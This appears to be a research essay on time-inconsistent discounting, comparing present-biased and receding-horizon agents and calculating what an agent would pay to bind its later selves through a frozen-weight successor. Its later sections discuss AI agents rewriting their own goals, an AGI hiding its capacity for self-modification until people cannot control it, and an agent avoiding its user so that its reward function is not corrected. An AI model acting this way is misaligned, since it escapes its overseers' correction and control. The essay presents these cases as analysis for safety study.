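Groneck, Ludwig and Zimper (2024), in *Who Saves More, the Naive or the Sophisticated Agent?*, explain why this happens. With logarithmic utility, the share that each later self spends does not depend on how much it inherits, so the present self cannot influence that share and gains nothing by predicting it correctly. They extend the comparison to a family of utility functions with a parameter $\theta$, which measures how strongly the consumer dislikes uneven spending and equals 1 in the logarithmic case. The sophisticated consumer saves a larger share of wealth than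 the naive one if $\theta$ is above 1, and a smaller share if $\theta$ is below 1. This holds for any positive discount weights, but it can fail if the consumer has a risky wage or cannot borrow.

An observer who saw only the spending might not notice any inconsistency. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* calls such plans "effectively consistent", because an agent whose tastes never change could have made them. A receding-horizon agent with $H=2$ and a long life spends half its stock at every step, and so does an agent with geometric weights and $\gamma=1/2$. If someone offered to bind their later selves, the geometric agent would give up nothing for this, but the receding-horizon agent would give up something to make self 2 spend all 50 remaining units. Self 1 places no value on anything self 2 saves for step 3.

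### Generations and golden eggs

Strotz compared a person's successive selves to a family of brothers. The oldest controls the income from an estate, and each year the oldest dies and the next takes over. The brother in charge can set up an irrevocable trust, or he can be especially generous to his favourites now, knowing they will be out of favour later.

*On second-best national saving and game-equilibrium growth* (Phelps and Pollak, 1968) studies a similar conflict on the scale of a nation. Each generation decides how much to save, and it cares about all later generations, but less than about itself. It gives its own consumption a weight of 1 and that of later generations weights of $\beta\delta$, $\beta\delta^2$, $\beta\delta^3$, .... Here $\delta$ is an ordinary discount factor, and $\beta$, when it is below 1, reduces the weight of every later generation by the same proportion.

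Suppose the generations share a fixed stock and each has logarithmic utility, with $\beta=0.7$ and $\delta=0.957$. Each generation would like all later ones to consume 4.3 per cent of the remaining stock, but each consumes 6.0 per cent when its turn comes.

Laibson (1997), in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, used the same weights for the successive selves of one person. They produce present bias, an extra preference for whatever is available now. The values of $\beta$ and $\delta$ above come from *The Hyperbolic Consumption Model* (Angeletos, Laibson and colleagues, 2001). A person with those values might have a choice between 10 units in year 10 and 12 units in year 11. Before year 10, $\beta$ applies to both rewards and cancels out. The 12 units are worth as much as $12 \times 0.957$, or about 11.5 units, in year 10, so the person plans to wait. In year 10, $\beta$ applies only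 to the later reward, which is now worth $12 \times 0.7 \times 0.957$, or about 8.0 units, so the person takes the 10.

Laibson's consumer is sophisticated and can precommit only by putting savings into an illiquid asset, which earns the same interest as the consumer's liquid account. Money from selling the asset or borrowing against it arrives one period after the consumer starts the transaction. Suppose that today's self leaves 5 units in the liquid account and 200 in the illiquid asset, and that tomorrow's wage is 30. Ignoring interest, tomorrow's self can spend at most 35. Tomorrow's self can start selling the asset, but the proceeds will go to the next self, whose spending it also wants to limit.

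This binding is incomplete, because today's self cannot stop tomorrow's self from spending the whole wage. That would take a contract requiring tomorrow's self to hand part of the wage to someone who would lock it away. Laibson excludes such contracts partly because tomorrow's self would want to renegotiate, and if the consumer's life has a known end, the arrangement unravels backwards from there. His other reason is that American courts would generally refuse to enforce them. Courts make people compensate others for losses but do not enforce penalties, and the person holding the contract loses nothing if the consumer fails to pay.

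According to Angeletos and colleagues, a sophisticated present-biased consumer with perfect commitment would behave much like one with geometric weights. In their simulations of saving over a lifetime, naive and sophisticated consumers made nearly identical choices. Tyson objects that economists came to treat sophistication as standard without defending it. Sophistication should not be assumed without defense in artificial agents either, since an agent's discount weights do not determine whether it can predict its later selves.

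### Why a receding window is not present bias

Present bias and a receding window both make an agent disagree with its later selves, and both can make it put things off. But the disagreement in Laibson's model is about how much extra weight the present deserves. A receding-horizon agent gives the present no extra weight over the other steps in its window, and its selves disagree about where counting should stop. As a result, the two agents can change their minds in opposite directions. Offer each of them the choice between 10 units at step 10 and 12 units at step 11:

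| Seen from | Present bias, $\beta=0.7$, $\delta=0.957$ | Receding horizon, $H=3$ |
|---|---|---|
| steps 1 to 7 | wait for 12 | indifferent |
| step 8 | wait for 12 | take 10 |
| step 9 | wait for 12 | wait for 12 |
| step 10 | take 10 | wait for 12 |

The present-biased agent plans to be patient and then gives in, while the receding-horizon agent becomes patient once step 11 enters its window.

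The present-biased agent would therefore use precommitment to make its later selves wait, whereas the receding-horizon agent at step 8 would use it to stop its later selves from waiting. Laibson's illiquid asset would be useless to the receding-horizon agent, since that asset protects savings from a self that is too eager to spend. In the spending problem with 100 units, self 1 needs something like a voucher that expires after step 2, so that self 2 has no reason to save any of it.

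### The view that no later self disagrees

All of these models treat an agent that limits its own options as several selves with different preferences. *The Revealed Preference Theory of Changing Tastes* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2005) instead interprets it as a single agent whose preferences stay the same and who limits its options to avoid temptation.

In their example, a consumer chooses between a liquid asset, which allows high spending early, and an illiquid one, which rules it out. The consumer picks the illiquid asset, but would have spent heavily with the liquid one. If there are two selves, the first has got its way at the second's expense. Gul and Pesendorfer point out that a single ranking, held in every period, explains the same choices:

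1. hold the illiquid asset and spend little early;
2. hold the liquid asset and spend heavily early;
3. hold the liquid asset and spend little early.

The consumer ranks the third outcome last because resisting temptation is unpleasant. Once the consumer holds the liquid asset, spending heavily is the best remaining choice by the consumer's preferences in every period, and the consumer is always better off without the temptation.

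Lipman and Pesendorfer (2011), in *Temptation*, survey models of this kind. In the basic one, which Gul and Pesendorfer published in 2001, each option $p$ has a commitment utility $u(p)$, which measures how good it is if nothing else is available, and a temptation utility $v(p)$. The value of facing a menu of options is

$$W = \max\,[u(p)+v(p)] - \max\, v(p),$$

where each maximum is over the options on the menu. The agent chooses the option with the highest $u+v$, and it pays a cost if it passes up something more tempting. Suppose that saving has $u=10$ and $v=0$, while splurging has $u=4$ and $v=3$. A menu with only saving on it is worth 10. If both are available, the agent still saves, but the menu is worth 7 because resisting costs 3. If splurging has $v=8$ instead, the agent gives in and the menu is worth 4.

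Strotz's consistent planner is the limiting case, in which temptation is so strong that the agent always gives in. Away from that limit, the theories make different predictions. An agent with $v=3$ would give up as many as 3 units to remove an option it was going to turn down anyway. Strotz's planner would give up nothing, because it only worries about options its later selves will take. But Gul and Pesendorfer show that no finite set of observed choices can separate Strotz's planner from a suitably chosen self-control agent near the limit.

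The interpretations differ on whether the later self minds being bound. Strotz expected that people who join the army or marry in order to settle down would sometimes regret it, since otherwise they would not have needed to bind themselves. In Gul and Pesendorfer's account, the later self is glad the tempting option is gone.

This may remain an open question for people, but a receding-horizon agent is a clearer case because its weights are part of its definition. In the choice between 10 and 12 units, self 8 gives the 12 units no weight and self 9 gives them full weight, and neither is made worse off by having to resist temptation. If self 8 forces the agent to take the 10 units, self 9 loses 2 units by its own count and would undo the arrangement if it could.

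## The successor each kind of agent would choose

Suppose an agent at step $k$ can settle what will act from step $k+1$ onwards. It might leave itself as it is, change its own code or build a replacement. Each possible successor $\sigma$ would act differently and so bring different rewards. The agent ranks successors in the same way as it ranks plans, by the weights it has at the moment of choice:

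$$V_k(\sigma) = \sum_{t \ge k} w_k(t)\,\mathbb{E}[\,r_t \mid \sigma\,].$$

Here $\mathbb{E}[\,r_t \mid \sigma\,]$ is the reward the agent expects at step $t$ if $\sigma$ takes over. The successor's own weights don't appear in the formula. They matter to the agent only because they determine what the successor will do.

### Freezing the weights

The ideal successor always gives each date the weight that its maker gave that date at step $k$. If $v_j(t)$ is the weight that the successor, standing at step $j$, puts on the reward at step $t$, then

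$$v_j(t) = w_k(t) \quad \text{for every } j > k \text{ and } t \ge j.$$

At each step $j$, this successor maximises the weighted sum of the remaining rewards, which is the only part of $V_k$ that can still change. It therefore does what its maker would have told it to do if the maker had known everything the successor has learned by then. No other successor with the same abilities can do better by the maker's measure, although some may do equally well.

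Lattimore and Hutter show that a designer can make an agent time-consistent by choosing any list of weights for step 1 and using that list at every later step. Apart from rescaling the weights, this is the only way to do it. An agent that builds its ideal successor uses this method, with its own present weights as the list.

A fixed-deadline agent gives every date up to $T$ a weight of 1 at every step, so freezing changes nothing and its ideal successor is a copy of itself.

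A receding-horizon agent at step $k$ gives a weight of 1 to the steps from $k$ to $k+H-1$. A successor that keeps those weights at those calendar dates is a fixed-deadline agent with its deadline at step $k+H-1$. If $H=10$ and the agent gets its first chance to bind at step 50, the successor's deadline is step 59:

| Standing at | Steps the unaltered agent would count | Steps the ideal successor counts |
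|---|---|---|
| step 51 | 51 to 60 | 51 to 59 |
| step 55 | 55 to 64 | 55 to 59 |
| step 59 | 59 to 68 | 59 |
| step 60 | 60 to 69 | none |

To preserve what it wants at step 50, the receding-horizon agent has to change the rule in its successor's program. An exact copy would keep the rule "count the next ten steps" and apply it afresh at step 51.

The successor's deadline depends on when the receding-horizon agent first gets the chance to build one. An agent that first gets the chance at step 51 would choose step 60, but its neighbouring self would choose a different deadline, so whichever self can act first decides. The agent thus replaces its moving window with a fixed deadline. That change is permanent as far as the maker's own interests extend, because the best successor a fixed-deadline agent can build is another agent with the same deadline.

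### The same step for hyperbolic weights

Miller and Yampolskiy (2019), in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, reach the same conclusion for an artificial general intelligence (AGI) with hyperbolic weights. Their AGI weights utility $t$ periods away by $1/(1+t)$. On Monday, it learns that on Tuesday it will choose between 16 units immediately and 30 units on Wednesday. On Monday, these options are worth 8 and 10 to it, so it wants its later self to wait. On Tuesday, they are worth 16 and 15, so it takes the 16.

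If the AGI can rewrite its utility function, it can prevent this by changing what it maximises to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \frac{1}{1+t+m}\,U(r_t),$$

where $r_t$ is the amount of resources it consumes $t$ periods from now, $U$ is the utility it gets from them, and $m$ is the number of periods since the change. On Tuesday, $m=1$, so the two options are worth 8 and 10, just as they were on Monday, and the AGI waits.

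How freezing affects an agent's patience depends on the weights it starts with. A frozen hyperbolic agent becomes more patient as it ages. Miller and Yampolskiy's AGI, for example, counts the next period half as heavily as the present one just after the freeze, and about 99 per cent as heavily after 99 periods. A frozen receding-horizon agent, by contrast, has fewer and fewer future periods to value until it reaches its deadline.

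| Maker's weights | Ideal successor, built at step $k$ | Same kind as the maker? | How far the successor looks as it ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed deadline $T$ | fixed deadline $T$ | yes | less far |
| Receding horizon $H$ | fixed deadline $k+H-1$ | no | less far |
| Geometric | geometric, same rate | yes | equally far |
| Hyperbolic | hyperbolic, counted from step $k$ | no | further |

Miller and Yampolskiy think the agent cannot, by definition, accept that its later self will want something else. If it were content for its later self to divide resources by other weights, those weights would already describe what it wants. This seems right for an agent whose weights express everything it cares about. A person might also care about letting their later self decide, but the definition of the receding-horizon agent excludes that concern.

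In *Resolving human inconsistency in a simple model*, Stuart Armstrong (2017) was less happy with freezing. Armstrong's model has a long-term reward and a short-term one, such as the pleasure of food or drugs, whose weight shrinks faster with delay. If the weights are multiplied by 0.99 and 0.5 respectively at each step, then ten steps after freezing, the long-term reward still has a weight of about 0.9, but the short-term reward has a weight of only about 0.001. The frozen agent has practically given up one of the two things it enjoyed. Armstrong also considered giving both rewards the same discount rate, or designing a new agent that would keep roughly the old mixture of pleasures.

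Vanessa Kosoy commented on the post that freezing is correct by definition, because an agent that has to design a new agent now will rationally pass on its current goals. Armstrong was asking what an inconsistent person ought to become, and a person's later pleasures presumably matter to that question, whereas Kosoy was describing what the present self would choose. Predicting an agent's successor requires knowing what the present self would choose.

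### Reasons to leave the weights alone

Miller and Yampolskiy do not conclude that every inconsistent AGI would rewrite itself. They give six reasons why it might not, at least at first:

1. It may be unable to, perhaps because its creators blocked changes to its utility function.
2. It may dislike being modified, or its goals may involve trade-offs that it could remove only by giving some of them up.
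3. It may be able to bind its later self by other means.
4. It may want to hide its capacity for self-modification until people can no longer control it.
5. Rewriting takes time that it would rather spend on something else.
6. Relativity may deprive it of a universal measure of elapsed time.

The reasons that involve delay have little force for a receding-horizon agent. Miller and Yampolskiy imagine an AGI racing to capture resources that the expansion of the universe is carrying out of reach, so that spending a few nanoseconds on rewriting itself would permanently reduce what it could capture. An agent with $H=10$ ignores nearly all of that loss. But it also loses something by postponing the rewriting. If the agent at step 50 waits three steps, the self that does the rewriting will choose a deadline at step 62. An agent that hides its intentions for longer than its window gains nothing from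 the binding.

A more serious possibility is that an agent binds its later selves without changing their utility function. Miller and Yampolskiy suggest that an AGI might reduce its later self's intelligence and resources, or corrupt the information that reaches it. The later self would know what its predecessor wanted and that its predecessor could reason better, so it might follow the old plan for fear of making a worse mistake on its own. This works only if the earlier self can say in advance what to do in most situations, and a weakened successor may blunder. Still, an observer can't conclude from an unchanged utility function that an agent has left its later selves free.

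Relativity poses a problem for any successor that relies on a clock. According to Miller and Yampolskiy, a later self that has to follow weights based on elapsed time could change how much time passes for it by travelling close to the speed of light or staying near a black hole. In practice, a receding-horizon agent has to find a clock that nobody can tamper with, because the successor it would build needs a calendar even though the agent itself does not.

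### Consistency without patience

According to the informal 2019 proposal that treats myopia as inconsistency, systems naturally tend to become consistent, since many would modify themselves in that direction. The proposal gives this as a reason to doubt its own conjecture that no training procedure can remove myopia completely. If systems do tend this way, a designer who trains a receding-horizon agent should not expect the agent to keep its moving window once it can change itself.

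An AI that wants results now would not make itself more patient, because it would then get fewer results now. It would alter itself only if the relative weights it gave to different times changed as time passed, and then only to make its future self agree with its present one. People sometimes infer that such an agent would also become far-sighted. In one online discussion, someone proposed giving an AI so steep a discount rate that a plan to take over the world in six months would not be worth a ten-minute phone call. A critic expected a competent AI to notice that this limit was thwarting its goals and remove it. The proposer answered that the discounting was part of the goals.

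The proposer was right that a receding-horizon agent with $H=10$ has no reason to give its successor a window of 1,000 steps, since such a successor would sacrifice rewards before step 59 for larger ones later. The agent would freeze the weights it places on rewards, so that the horizon gets closer with every step. As the critic suspected, an AI that achieves less than it could may eventually lose out to one that achieves more, but this competition between systems gives the impatient agent itself no motive to change.

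An agent could also become consistent in a way that does lengthen its horizon. The 2019 proposal warns that if an agent's successive selves could bargain with one another, they would stop disagreeing and the agent would no longer be myopic. Suppose all the selves of an agent with $H=3$ agreed to maximise the sum of their valuations. Step 1 lies in one self's window, step 2 in two, and every later step in three, so the compromise weights are 1, 2, 3, 3, 3 and so on, with no deadline. A self that can bind its successors has no reason to compromise, because freezing gives it everything it wants. But if binding is impossible and the selves can rely on one another to cooperate, a short moving window might become an unlimited one.

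### What the argument assumes

The claim that a receding-horizon agent would choose a binding successor rests on six premises:

1. The agent judges successors by its present weights.
2. It foresees that its later selves will depart from its plan.
3. Its present window competes with later ones for something.
4. It can build the successor it wants.
5. Its later selves cannot undo the binding.
6. The binding costs less than it gains.

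**Judging by present weights.** *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) shows what can happen when an agent does not judge the future by its present values. In one example, a chess-playing agent finds a bug in its text interface that lets it replace its own utility function with one that always returns the maximum. If the agent scores the future by whatever utility function it will have at that point, it makes the replacement and no longer needs to win at chess. If it scores the future by its present utility function, and predicts how the change would affect its play, it leaves the bug alone. Similarly, a receding-horizon agent that scored successors by their own weights would have no reason to freeze anything. It might even prefer the successor with the longest window, since a longer window allows a larger total.

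Everitt and Filan's group also prove in general that if an agent judges by its present utility function and correctly predicts the effects of modifying itself, every version of itself that it chooses will act as well, by the original utility function, as the original would have. This makes precise computer scientist Stephen Omohundro's argument that intelligent systems will tend to preserve their goals. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proves the related result that an agent will not choose to change its utility function or its discounting.

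Both proofs assume geometric discounting. Hibbard starts with a more general framework that includes a receding-horizon agent, which counts rewards up to a constant distance ahead. For the proof about self-modification, Hibbard replaces the general discounting with a constant geometric rate to keep the formulas simple. This also excludes the case in which the conclusion fails. A receding-horizon agent that wants to preserve its present goals has to change its discounting, so it rewrites its code for the same reason that a fixed-deadline agent leaves its code alone. Everitt and Filan's group mention a similar case. An agent whose utility function changes as it learns what people value will, if it foresees this, want to turn itself into one that no longer learns.

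*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses a small grid world to isolate the effect of foresight. An agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its designers want diamonds, but its initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks, and a visit to the user's square corrects the mistake. Two versions of the agent both judge the future by their present reward function. One foresees that it would stop gathering rocks if corrected, so it avoids the user and keeps gathering them. The other plans as if its present reward function would direct all its later actions, so it has no reason to avoid the user and ends up gathering diamonds.

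The later self in this example disagrees about what to collect rather than about which dates count, but the same reasoning applies. A naive receding-horizon agent expects its later selves to carry out its plan anyway, so it would give up nothing to bind them. Whether a system is naive may depend on how its designers train it. Q-learning, a standard method, values each action as though the best actions will follow it. The reward-tampering paper draws on earlier analyses suggesting that this method tends to produce agents that ignore disagreement with their later selves. Some versions of SARSA, which uses the actions the agent will actually take, may produce agents that take this disagreement into account.

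An agent that doesn't foresee the effects of self-modification can still end up with a bad successor. Everitt, Filan and their colleagues prove that such an agent is indifferent between modifying itself and not doing so. It won't constrain its later selves on purpose, but it may damage or replace itself by accident.

The reward-tampering paper also states an assumption behind the formula for $V_k(\sigma)$, that the agent's goals affect the world only through its actions. If other people or systems can inspect a successor's goals and respond to them, the ideal successor may be different. Miller and Yampolskiy describe how an AGI vulnerable to blackmail might benefit from visibly making itself averse to giving in. Even a fixed-deadline agent might have reason to build something other than a copy of itself if, for instance, others would trade only with an agent that still cared about its reputation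 after the deadline.

**Competition between windows.** Suppose a receding-horizon agent answers a stream of unrelated questions and immediately gets one unit for each correct answer. Its actions at step 55 don't affect its rewards at step 60 or later, which fall outside the window of its self at step 50. Its later selves will answer as well as they can, as the self at step 50 wants, so a binding successor would add nothing. The disagreement starts to matter if the agent can use step 55 to prepare for a reward at step 62. The self at step 55 counts that reward and may skip a question to get it, while the self at step 50 counts only the lost unit. Here the conflict is over time, but it can also be over money, energy, computing power or an opportunity that comes only once.

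**The ability to build a successor.** The model used by Everitt and Filan's group lets the agent change itself in any way at any time. This exaggerates what real systems can do, but it is harmless for the group's purposes because an agent that refrains from harmful changes when it could make any change will also refrain when it is less capable. The prediction about receding-horizon agents is harder to extend to weaker agents. An agent that would like to freeze its weights may not know how to write them into a new program, or may lack access to its own code. But it may not need to touch its code if it can start another program, hire someone or set up an arrangement that runs without the agent.

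An agent that rewrites itself can bind its future behavior more reliably than a person who locks away savings, because the person's later self still exists and may look for a way to get the money out. If a receding-horizon agent replaces its own weights at step 50, no receding-horizon self remains at step 51 to object, and the new agent wants to keep its deadline. If the agent instead builds a separate program and keeps running beside it, its next self will want the program to care about step 60 as well. The agent could try to change the program or build a rival, and the outcome would depend on whether the agent or the program has more control.

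**Gains and losses.** Binding a later self gains the agent at most what it would otherwise lose to the disagreement, which depends on the environment and can be zero. A fixed-deadline agent's gain is always zero if its successors would be equally capable, so it won't make the change if it would lose anything by doing so. If it would lose nothing, it is indifferent between staying as it is and building something that acts identically. Hibbard's proof breaks such ties with a rule that the agent modifies itself only for a strict improvement, since the effort would otherwise be pointless. A receding-horizon agent has a strict gain whenever its later selves would take reward out of its present window and it can stop them with little loss.

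### What neither agent cares about

The derivation determines what the ideal successor does only up to the deadline. Suppose the receding-horizon agent at step 50 can choose between three successors that act identically through step 59. At step 60, one switches itself off, another continues earning reward, and the third begins a hundred-year plan. The agent values all three equally because they differ only at steps with a weight of 0. A fixed-deadline agent with its deadline at step 59 would also value them equally.

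Neither agent would choose a successor that gives up reward within the agent's window for reward at later dates. Even a successor that gives the steps after 59 a weight of only 0.001 would give up a unit at step 55 for anything over 1,000 units after step 59. But the agent would lose no reward within its window by choosing a successor that puts the window first and uses later dates only to break ties. Such a successor could prepare for the period after the deadline while the window is still open, for example by using idle computing time to plan, as long as this didn't reduce the reward within the window.

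One of the equally good successors is an agent that keeps the deadline at step 59 and returns to a receding horizon at step 60. Its maker loses nothing, and the restored agent would then have reason to bind its own successor to steps 60 to 69. Whether the receding horizon returns in this way or disappears for good depends on design details that the maker's weights don't determine. Hibbard's rule for ties gives a fixed-deadline agent a reason to remain as it is, but it doesn't help a receding-horizon agent choose what to write for step 60, because that agent is already rewriting itself.

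Everitt and Filan's group showed that a far-sighted agent modifies itself only in harmless ways, but their result gives no protection here either. Harm in that result is defined by the agent's own utility function, and under a fixed-deadline agent's weights, all possible actions after the deadline are equally good.

Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, found a gradual version of this problem in agents with geometric weights. They consider an agent that is nearly perfect, in the sense that its choices cost it at most a small amount $\epsilon$ of expected value, as seen from the start. A bad self-modification that takes effect at step $t$ hardly matters from step 1, because the agent discounts the damage by $\gamma^{t-1}$. By the time step $t$ arrives, the loss can therefore be as large as

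$$\frac{\epsilon}{\gamma^{t-1}},$$

up to the most that the agent could possibly lose, $1/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.95$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the limit reaches 20 units, which is everything, after a little over 100 steps. This is a worst case, and the loss does not grow in this way if the agent optimises perfectly but has slightly wrong beliefs or goals.

Tětek and colleagues leave undiscounted finite-horizon agents for future work, but the same reasoning applies to them. From the start, a fixed-deadline agent gives full weight to a loss at any step up to $T$, so a nearly perfect agent can expect to lose no more than $\epsilon$ before its deadline, however long it runs. This limit no longer applies from step $T+1$ onward.

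## What a binding successor is worth: a worked example

Whether a receding-horizon agent binds its later selves depends partly on how much it must give up to do so. The most it would give up varies from problem to problem, but we can calculate it exactly for a simple spending problem. The example below and its numbers are invented.

Each agent starts with 900 units and can spend them at any rate. Unspent units earn no interest, and no new ones arrive. Spending $c$ units at a step brings a reward of $\log c$. Equal proportional changes in spending therefore change the reward equally, so raising spending from 100 to 200 adds as much reward as raising it from 200 to 400. This makes both agents prefer to spread their spending evenly over the steps whose rewards they count.

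### Three hundred units

The fixed-deadline agent has $T=3$ and plans to spend 300 units at each step. At step 2 it has 600 units left for two steps, and at step 3 it has 300 left for one, so it spends 300 each time however often it replans. A binding successor would also spend 300 at each step, so the agent would give up no units to have one.

The receding-horizon agent has $H=3$ and starts with the same plan. But at step 2 its window runs to step 4, so it divides its 600 units by three and spends 200. At step 3, it divides the remaining 400 by three and spends 133.3.

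| Agent | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Left after step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-deadline, $T=3$ | 300 | 300 | 300 | 0 |
| Receding-horizon, $H=3$, unbound | 300 | 200 | 133.3 | 266.7 |
| Receding-horizon, $H=3$, after paying 300 for a binding successor | 200 | 200 | 200 | 0 |

Since logarithms turn products into sums, the unbound agent's spending is worth this much to self 1:

$$\log 300 + \log 200 + \log 133.3 = \log 8{,}000{,}000 = 3\log 200.$$

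Self 1 would be equally happy with a steady 200 units per step, the geometric mean of the three amounts. That would take only 600 units, provided the later selves stick to it. The ideal successor, a fixed-deadline agent with its deadline at step 3, would ensure that they do. Self 1 is therefore as well off with 600 units and a binding successor as with 900 units and no binding, so it would give up as many as 300 units, a third of its stock, for that successor.

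Most of that amount comes from the 266.7 units that the unbound agent still holds after step 3, which are worthless to self 1. The other 33.3 units come from uneven spending. The unbound agent spends 633.3 units inside the first window, but 600 units spent evenly would be worth as much to self 1.

*Short-term planning and the life-cycle consumption puzzle* (Caliendo and Aadland, 2004) describes the same leftover in a model of saving over a working life. The saver always plans to use up the account within the planning window, but never does so before the end of life because the window keeps moving. With a wage of \$40,000 and 6 per cent interest, simulated savers with windows of 10, 15 and 20 years reach retirement at 65 with about \$190,000, \$315,000 and \$445,000. At age 25, none of these savers gives any weight to that money.

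A window of three also has some precedent. In *Short Planning Horizons and the Save More Tomorrow Program*, Cottle Hunt and Findley (2020) report that the economist Milton Friedman thought people spend about a third of any temporary income, which implies that they plan three years ahead.

### Longer windows

An unbound agent with a stock of $W$ and a window of $H$ steps spends a share $1/H$ of whatever it has left. At step $j$ it therefore spends

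$$\frac{W}{H}\left(1-\frac{1}{H}\right)^{j-1}.$$

Over the first window, the exponent runs from 0 to $H-1$ and averages $(H-1)/2$, so the geometric mean of the agent's spending is

$$\frac{W}{H}\left(1-\frac{1}{H}\right)^{(H-1)/2}.$$

Spending this amount steadily for $H$ steps takes $H$ times as much. The rest of the stock is what self 1 would give up for a binding successor. As a share of $W$, that is

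$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{H}\right)^{(H-1)/2}.$$

| Window $H$ | Most that self 1 would pay | Unspent after $H$ steps if unbound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 29.3% | 25.0% |
| 3 | 33.3% | 29.6% |
| 10 | 37.8% | 34.9% |
| very long | 39.3% | 36.8% |

An agent with $H=1$ spends everything immediately, so its later selves have nothing to disagree about and a binding successor is worth nothing to it. As the window $H$ grows, the value of a binding successor rises, quickly at first, towards a limit of $1-e^{-1/2}$. Even a very long window does not make the agent nearly consistent, because by the time it reaches the end of its first window, it has moved its cut-off by a whole window's length, whether that is ten steps or a million.

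These figures assume that the agent could keep running until at least step $2H-1$, the last step that the last self in the first window counts. If the agent with $H=3$ knew that everything would end at step 3, it would spend 300 units at each step, like the fixed-deadline agent.

In Cottle Hunt and Findley's own results, by contrast, commitment is worth less as the planning window grows. They model workers with short planning windows who join Save More Tomorrow, a programme that commits employees in advance to saving part of their future pay raises. For a worker who plans one year ahead and saves 20 per cent of each raise, the programme is worth as much as a 50 per cent increase in consumption throughout life. For a worker who plans fifteen years ahead and saves 10 per cent of each raise, it is worth about 1 per cent.

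The two calculations measure the value of commitment differently. Cottle Hunt and Findley add up utility over the whole lifetime, and the programme helps because it moves money past the worker's window to retirement. A young worker who counts only the next five years would see a smaller pay rise and no benefit, and would pay nothing to join. (The model assumes that employers enrol workers and doesn't address whether workers would choose the programme.) The receding-horizon agent, by contrast, values a commitment that keeps its stock from leaving the window.

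### Why foresight does not help

The agent in the example could be naive or sophisticated, since both would spend 300, 200 and 133.3. Suppose self 1 spends $c$ and leaves $900-c$. A naive self 1 expects its later selves to spend half of the remainder each. A sophisticated self 1 correctly expects them to spend a third and then two ninths. Their valuations are

$$\text{naive:}\quad \log c + \log\tfrac{900-c}{2} + \log\tfrac{900-c}{2}$$

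$$\text{sophisticated:}\quad \log c + \log\tfrac{900-c}{3} + \log\tfrac{2(900-c)}{9}$$

Both equal $\log c + 2\log(900-c)$ plus a constant, so both are highest at $c=300$. Foresight changes only the constant, so self 1 learns that it will get less than it hoped but has no better choice. This is Pollak's result for logarithmic utility. Groneck and colleagues point out that the naive agent's choices are therefore best replies to one another, even though each rests on a false prediction.

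In the stopping problem, foresight alone could give self 1 everything that binding would, but in the spending problem it only gives self 1 a reason to pay for binding. A naive agent would offer nothing for a binding successor, so the table shows the prices a sophisticated agent would pay.

### Other utility functions

Foresight does change spending under other utility functions. The family that Groneck and colleagues study is

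$$u(c)=\frac{c^{1-\theta}}{1-\theta},$$

where $\theta$ is again the dislike of uneven spending, with $\theta=1$ for logarithmic utility. Foresight raises an inconsistent agent's saving when $\theta$ is above 1 and lowers it when $\theta$ is below 1, and the discount weights have no effect on this direction. This is surprising, because one would expect a person who understood their own present bias to save more. Groneck and colleagues explain that this intuition treats the later selves as naive, when a sophisticated agent has to respond to later selves who are sophisticated too.

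Their theorem requires every date up to the end of life to have some positive weight, and a receding-horizon agent gives most dates a weight of zero. Solving the case of $H=2$ directly, for an agent with a long life, gives the same pattern:

| $\theta$ | Share spent per step, naive | Share spent per step, sophisticated | Cost of the disagreement to self 1, naive | Cost of the disagreement to self 1, sophisticated |
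|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 62% | 27% | 19% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 29% | 29% |
| 2 | 50% | 38% | 33% | 42% |

The value of a binding successor is the largest share of the stock that self 1 could give up to get one without ending up worse off. A sophisticated self 1 knows that self 2 will spend only part of what it receives. If $\theta$ is above 1, self 1 passes on more to make up for this, because it strongly wants to avoid very low spending at step 2. If $\theta$ is below 1, it passes on less and spends more itself. With logarithmic utility, the two reactions cancel.

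Foresight can therefore leave self 1 worse off by its own standards. At $\theta=2$ every self saves more, including self 2, but self 1 wanted self 2 to save nothing. The effect is extreme when $\theta$ is very large. With 900 units and a life of 100 steps, a sophisticated agent with $H=2$ would then spend about 9 units at each step. It would look very patient, yet it would give up as many as about 882 units to have the rest spent within its two-step window.

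The differences are much smaller in the realistic cases that Groneck and colleagues simulate, where the weights fall gradually. At $\theta=2$, foresight lowers spending by 0.8 per cent at the start of life and raises it by 1.4 per cent at the end, but the differences at $\theta=0.5$ are very large. They also find that, with logarithmic utility, the naive and sophisticated agents spend slightly different amounts when the last wage is uncertain. In their three-period example with present bias, the naive agent spends 40.8 per cent of its average lifetime income in the first period and the sophisticated agent 41.0 per cent. They describe this as extra saving, but their figures show extra spending. A receding-horizon agent in an uncertain world might therefore gain or lose a little from foresight even with logarithmic utility.

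### What the price depends on

The agent gives up units for a binding successor because all its selves draw on one stock. If it received 300 units at each step and they expired at the end of that step, self 2 could save nothing for step 4, and the agent would give up nothing for a binding successor. The agent must also prefer to spread out its spending. If each unit brought the same reward whenever the agent spent it, self 1 could spend all 900 units at once and lose nothing.

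Borissov, Pakhnin and Wendner (2021), in *The Neoclassical Growth Model with Time-Inconsistent Decision Making and Perfect Foresight*, remark that with logarithmic utility almost nothing depends on the interest rate. If unspent units grow by 10 per cent per step, the unbound agent spends 300, 220 and 161.3, and a binding successor that starts with 600 units spends 200, 220 and 242. The three amounts multiply to 10,648,000 in both cases, so self 1 would still give up 300 units for a binding successor.

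The agent's spending may not reveal this willingness to pay, even when utility is not logarithmic. *Equivalent Representations of Non-Exponential Discounting Models* shows that, when interest rates are constant, some time-consistent household would spend exactly as a household with a short horizon does. Changing interest rates could reveal the difference. Borissov and colleagues prove that, for utility functions of the kind above, naive agents with present bias who foresee prices correctly match the spending of an agent with geometric weights only if utility is logarithmic or the interest rate is constant.

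The value of 300 units also assumes that the lock is perfect and takes no resources to run. Suppose self 1 could bind self 2 but not self 3. It would spend 300 units and make self 2 spend 300, but self 3 would spend only 100 of the last 300 and save the rest. By the same method, this partial lock is worth only about 35 units to self 1, so nearly all the value of binding comes from controlling the last step of the window.

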